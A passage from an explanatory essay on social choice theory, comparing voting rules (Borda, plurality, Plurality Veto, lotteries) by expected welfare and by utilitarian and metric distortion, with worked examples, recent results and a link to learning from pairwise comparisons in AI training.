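| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | A |
| Mostly high (density rises in proportion to utility) | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | B |
| Mostly low (exponential distribution) | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | A |

When most utilities are high, a voter's first and second choices tend to be close in utility, so avoiding the last choice matters more. When most are low, the first choice tends to stand out. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that, in general, a rising density of utilities moves the best rule towards one that counts only last places, and a falling density moves it towards plurality.

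No scoring rule elects C here, because A has more first places than C and fewer last places. The theorems assume that everyone's utilities come from the same distribution, so voters have equal stakes on average. But in the example, the 45 voters have much more at stake than the other 55, so C has the greatest total utility.

The theorems also matter less in large electorates than they may seem to, because candidates who differ in popularity only by chance have almost the same average utility. With a million voters and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a candidate's average utility typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.0003, so even the best rule is choosing between nearly equal candidates.

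When some candidates are more popular than others, Boutilier and colleagues propose working out the points from a sample of real utilities. Finding the best points is computationally hard, though they could do it in practice. In their experiments, both these rules and the Borda count lost very little welfare on average.

### Points for Nash welfare and other power means

Armstrong and Mattei extended this approach from total welfare to the other power means, including Nash welfare. They replace the expected utility of each place with the expected value of (*u*^*p* − 1)/*p*, where *u* is the utility and *p* is the power. For Nash welfare, where *p* is 0, they use the expected logarithm of utility.

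With three candidates and evenly spread utilities, the expected logarithms for first, second and third place are −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6, which rescale to 1, 2/3 and 0 points. In the example, B now gets 66.7 points, A 55 and C 45, so B wins instead of A. For other powers *p*, second place gets 2/(*p* + 3) points, and B beats A when *p* is below about 0.64. With this distribution, Armstrong and Mattei's conditions hold only for *p* above −1/2, because at lower powers a few utilities near zero can dominate the average.

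If utilities have an upper limit and a lower limit above zero, the best points approach 1, 1, 0 as *p* falls towards minus infinity. These are the points of the veto rule, which elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last. As *p* rises towards infinity, the best points approach 1, 0, 0, which are the points of plurality. Plurality is therefore close to the best rule for someone who cares only about how happy the happiest voter is. Few people would defend that aim, but Apesteguia and colleagues remark that its link with plurality makes it more important in democratic institutions than one might expect.

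For most powers the result is exact only in the limit of a large electorate. Total welfare is a sum with one term for each voter, and so is the logarithm of Nash welfare. Other power means take a root of the whole sum, so one voter's effect depends on everyone else's utilities. In a large electorate each voter's effect is small, and a sum of separate terms becomes a good approximation. For Nash welfare, Armstrong and Mattei found the exact points for any number of voters. With 100 voters and three candidates, second place should get 0.6661 points, compared with 0.6667 in the large-electorate limit.

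Armstrong and Mattei also ran experiments with 100 voters and 20 candidates. No single standard scoring rule came close to the best possible welfare for every distribution and every power. When voters and candidates had positions in a space, the best points to award for each rank often followed patterns that the theory does not predict. The Borda count still did almost as well as the best rule they found when positions were spread evenly over a cube. Voters' utilities are not independent in such a space, because nearby voters like the same candidates. They concede that assuming independence is "quite misaligned with reality".

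Some voting rules choose the winner by lottery, giving each candidate a chance proportional to their points. Under the same assumptions, the best lottery of this kind for every power is to draw one ballot and elect its first choice. The voter drawn values that candidate most, and to everyone else the candidate is worth as much on average as any other. But in the experiments even the best of these lotteries produced much less welfare than the best rules without chance.

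### The worst case

A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total welfare to the elected candidate's. To find it, we look for the rankings, and the utilities consistent with them, that maximise this ratio.

Without some limit on utilities, the ratio can always be infinite, because one voter who ranks the winner last might value another candidate at a billion units. Most researchers therefore assume that each voter's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, note that such a limit can be seen as giving all voters equal influence, which is also the usual defence of relative utilitarianism.

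*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that, to find the worst case, we need to check only utilities where each voter divides the 1 unit equally among their top few candidates and gives the rest nothing. With three candidates, each voter's utilities are then 1, 0, 0 or ½, ½, 0 or ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, so we can work out the 100-voter example by hand.

| Option elected | Worst case | Best option's welfare | Elected option's welfare | Ratio |
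|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 45 value only C, and the 55 value all three equally | C: 63.3 | 18.3 | 3.45 |
| B | Everyone values only their first choice | A: 55 | 0 | Unbounded |
| C | The 55 value only A, and the 45 value all three equally | A: 70 | 15 | 4.67 |

B, the compromise, does worst because nobody ranks it first, so the rankings are consistent with it being worthless to everyone. But when the example's actual utilities are rescaled so that each voter's add up to 1, the totals are about 23.6 for A, 34.6 for B and 41.8 for C. Electing B then gives a ratio of 1.21, compared with 1.77 for A, the safest choice in the table.

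A lottery can hedge between these cases. Ebadian and colleagues give a fast method for finding the lottery with the smallest worst-case ratio for any set of rankings. Here that lottery elects A with probability 45.8%, B with 14.2% and C with 40.0%, and its worst-case ratio is 1.74. Drawing one ballot at random gives 1.98.

Whatever the rankings, the plurality winner among *m* candidates is the first choice of at least 1/*m* of voters, and a voter's first choice is worth at least 1/*m* to them. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/*m*². No candidate's average can exceed 1, so the best candidate's average is at most *m*² times the winner's. No deterministic rule can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

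With lotteries, the distortion of the best rule grows only with the square root of *m*. To see why it must grow, suppose there are 1,000 voters and 100 candidates, and ten of the candidates are each ranked first by 100 voters. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten a chance of 10% or less. Suppose that candidate's supporters value nobody else, while all other voters value every candidate equally. The candidate's welfare is then 109, and every other candidate's is 9. The lottery's average welfare is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so its distortion is at least about 5.7.

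Growth rates are of little use for elections with only a few candidates, so Ebadian and colleagues calculated exact figures. In the table, a "lottery" gives each candidate a chance of winning proportional to its points. The harmonic lottery gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

| Rule | 2 candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring rule found without chance | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
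| Plurality lottery (one ballot at random) | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Borda lottery | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| Harmonic lottery | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best scoring lottery | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |

With three to five candidates, the harmonic lottery beats a variant whose guarantee is better when there are very many candidates. The best scoring lottery is close to the limit for any lottery, which is at least 2.30 with five candidates.

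### Why the two approaches can favour opposite rules

Suppose 30 voters rank four candidates as follows:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | P, S, Q, R |
| 10 | Q, S, R, P |
| 10 | R, S, P, Q |

S wins the Borda count with 60 points to 40 for each of the others, and beats each of them head-to-head by 20 votes to 10. Plurality produces a three-way tie between P, Q and R.

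If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the four places are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on average. S then has an expected total welfare of 18, against 14 for each of the others, so the average-case approach favours S. But if voters value only their first choice, S is worth nothing to anyone, and the ratio is infinite. If P, Q or R is elected, the ratio is always finite, because ten voters rank the winner first. It is about 6.3 at worst, so the worst-case approach favours any of these three over S.

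The rankings don't show how much voters like S compared with their favourite. An average-case analysis uses a typical value for that utility, while a worst-case analysis uses whatever value makes the winner look worst. This is why the Borda count has unbounded distortion even though it is the best rule on average when utilities are evenly spread. Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, also has unbounded distortion.

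I would not treat plurality's worst-case guarantee as a reason to choose it. With four candidates, even the best scoring rule that doesn't use chance guarantees only about an eighth of the highest possible welfare. Expected welfare is a more useful measure for a group that votes often on similar questions and can learn about its members' utilities. The worst case deserves more weight when a decision is hard to reverse and little is known about voters' utilities, but then the group should also consider a lottery.

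### When cost is distance

Another way to limit the worst case is to assume that voters and candidates have positions in some space, and that each voter's loss is their distance from the winner. Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced this version, called metric distortion, in 2015. The rule uses only the voters' rankings, and its distortion is the worst possible ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the smallest total for any candidate. This version doesn't require rescaling utilities, because the distances limit each other. For example, if you are near one candidate, your distance from any other candidate must be close to the distance between the two candidates.

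Suppose two candidates, X and Y, are 2 miles apart, half the voters prefer each, and the rule elects X. The voters who prefer Y may live in the same place as Y, while those who prefer X live halfway between the two. Voters are then 1.5 miles from X on average and 0.5 miles from Y, a ratio of 3. If the rule elected Y instead, swapping the two candidates' positions in this example would give the same ratio, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Tossing a coin would give an expected average distance of 1 mile, a ratio of 2.

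More generally, suppose a share *s* of the voters prefers X to Y, and the distance between X and Y is *D*.

- Each voter who prefers X is at least *D*/2 from Y, so the average cost of Y is at least *sD*/2.
- For each of the other voters, X costs at most *D* more than Y, so the average cost of X exceeds that of Y by at most (1 − *s*)*D*.

X's total distance from the voters is therefore at most 2/*s* − 1 times Y's. If *s* is at least one half, this ratio is at most 3, so a Condorcet winner's total distance is never more than three times the best candidate's. In the 100-voter example, the worst ratios are 2.64 for A and 3.44 for both B and C. B's ratio is now bounded because the 45 voters who prefer B to A cannot be very close to A unless B is close to A too.

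It took longer to find a rule that guarantees 3 when there is no Condorcet winner. Anshelevich and colleagues proved a bound of 5 for Copeland's rule, and in 2019 Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang lowered the best bound to about 4.24 with a new rule. In 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found a rule with a bound of 3.

Fatih Kizilkaya and David Kempe then found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee, called Plurality Veto:

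1. Each voter gives one token to their first choice.
2. The voters take turns. Each removes a token from the candidate they like least among those who still have tokens.
3. When one token is left, the candidate who has it wins.

In the example, A starts with 55 tokens, C with 45 and B with none. C's 45 voters remove tokens from A, and A's 55 voters remove tokens from C until C has none left, so A wins. The proportional veto core, which gives all candidates equal weight at the start, elected B on the same rankings. Plurality Veto rules out any candidate who is nobody's first choice.

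The proof that Plurality Veto guarantees 3 is short. Pair each voter *v* with the voter *u* whose token *v* removed, and pair the one voter who never had a turn with the voter who gave the last token. When *v* removed *u*'s token, the eventual winner *w* still had tokens, so *v* likes *w* at least as much as *u*'s first choice *t*. Let *o* be the best candidate. Going from *v* to *t* by way of *o* and *u* cannot be shorter than going directly, so the distance from *v* to *w* is at most

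(*v* to *o*) + (*o* to *u*) + (*u* to *t*).

The last distance, from *u* to *t*, is at most the distance from *u* to *o*, because *t* is *u*'s first choice. So the distance from *v* to *w* is at most the distance from *v* to *o* plus twice the distance from *u* to *o*. Each voter appears once as *v* and once as *u*, so adding up all the pairs shows that the voters' total distance to *w* is at most three times their total distance to *o*.

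According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026), a rule with a distortion of *D* for average cost has a distortion of at most *D* + 2 for many other measures, including the cost to the worst-off voter. Plurality Veto has a distortion of 3 for average cost, so its distortion for the worst-off voter's cost is at most 5.

However, a limit on the ratio of average distances does not limit lost welfare. Suppose each voter's utility is 10 minus their distance from the winner. If the best candidate is 3 units away on average and the winner is 9 units away, the ratio is 3, but average utility falls from 7 to 1.

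Rules that use less information have weaker guarantees. In *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, Lin and Wang (2026) studied rules that use only the share of voters who prefer one candidate to another, for each pair of candidates. They proved that the best distortion a deterministic rule of this kind can guarantee is between 3.18 and 3.83. Full rankings are therefore worth collecting even if you plan to compare candidates two at a time.

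### Lotteries that beat 3

Drawing one ballot at random has a metric distortion of just under 3, and for years nobody found a lottery that did clearly better in large elections. In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues reached 2.753. Several improvements in 2026 lowered the figure to 2.5 and then to 2.1441, and Cai and colleagues lowered it to 2.1248. No lottery can guarantee less than 2.1126, so any further improvement must be small. The main ideas for the analysis by Cai and colleagues came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

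Their lottery comes from a game. In a simple version, a defender chooses a lottery over the candidates and draws two candidates from it, and an attacker names a third. A randomly chosen voter then picks their favourite of the three. The defender's best lottery is one where no candidate the attacker names does better than a third draw from the same lottery would. The group elects a winner by drawing one candidate from this lottery, which gives A a 65% chance and C a 35% chance in the 100-voter example. This version has a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33. The rule that reaches 2.1248 changes how strongly the game rewards the attacker.

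Lotteries like these can give a chance to many candidates, including some whom most voters would find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that every election has a lottery over at most two candidates with a distortion below 3. In general, their proof guarantees only an unimaginably small improvement, and no such lottery can always do better than 7/3. The guarantee is much better if one candidate is the first choice of a large share *r* of the voters, when it becomes

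3 − 2*r*²/(1 − *r* + *r*²).

For A, *r* is 0.55. Electing A with 73% probability and C with 27% therefore guarantees a ratio of about 2.20, compared with 2.64 for electing A outright.

### Candidates who arrive one at a time

All these guarantees assume that voters see the whole list of candidates before the group decides. A hiring committee may have to decide after each interview whether to keep its current choice or switch to the new applicant, and may be unable to go back to anyone it has turned down. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) studies this problem.

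When each voter's utilities add up to 1, the lowest distortion a rule can achieve without using chance now grows with the number of voters as well as the number of candidates. With eight voters and five candidates, it is at least 25. The best scoring rule applied to all five candidates at once has a distortion of about 11.4.

The loss is smaller when welfare is measured by each voter's distance from the winner. With three candidates, the best possible guarantee worsens from 3 to √13 (about 3.61). With any number of candidates, Ghasemi and colleagues give a rule that guarantees about 4.24. They also show that rules like Plurality Veto do not carry over directly to this setting.

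A committee that draws a ballot at random loses nothing by narrowing the field as it interviews instead of waiting until the end. It can choose one member by lot before the first interview and always keep that member's favourite so far. The final choice is then that member's favourite of all the applicants.

### Voters whose rankings are uncertain

Worst-case results usually assume that voters rank candidates perfectly, however small the differences between them. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, instead assume that voters sometimes put two candidates in the wrong order, and do so more often when they like the two almost equally. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a voter ranks X above Y with a probability of

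1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*(*X*) − *u*(*Y*)))),

where a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. If *β* is 5, a voter ranks two candidates correctly about 62% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.1, and more than 99% of the time when they differ by 1.

In a large electorate, we can infer from these mistakes how strongly voters feel. If voters in the example with P, Q, R and S again value only their first choice, they are indifferent between the other three candidates, so they order them at random, and S comes second only about a third of the time. Utilities that make S worthless would therefore almost never produce the rankings that made S look like a good compromise.

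This reverses the usual verdict on the rules. The Borda count and Copeland's rule both have a distortion of at most

*β*(1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)),

however many candidates there are. For a *β* of 5 this is about 5.07. Plurality can still suffer badly from vote splitting, and with 100 candidates and the same *β* its distortion can reach about 49. The distortion of drawing a ballot at random grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

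Plurality Veto also gets worse as candidates are added, but the evidence against it is weaker. Its distortion is at least *β*/6 times the natural logarithm of the number of candidates. This lower bound exceeds the limit for the Borda count only when there are more than 400 candidates.

Alipour and Goyal connect their result to the training of AI language models. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, and the usual method for learning from these comparisons assumes the same formula. Some methods for learning from comparisons resemble the Borda count, and the result gives them a guarantee that does not depend on the number of possible answers. Ge and colleagues, who also have AI training in mind, assume that a voter's utility for an answer depends on a fixed number of features. They prove limits on distortion that depend on the number of features instead of the number of answers.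 When utilities must add up to 1, adding a copy of an existing answer can change how much the original is worth to a voter, and their approach also avoids this problem.

The guarantee for the Borda count depends on *β* being the same for everyone. If a careful voter and a careless one have the same utilities, the careful voter ranks the candidates more consistently, and the formula treats this as a stronger preference. The model therefore compares utilities between people by how often they make mistakes. As voters become more accurate, *β* and the limit on distortion both rise, and with perfectly accurate voters the Borda count again has no guarantee.
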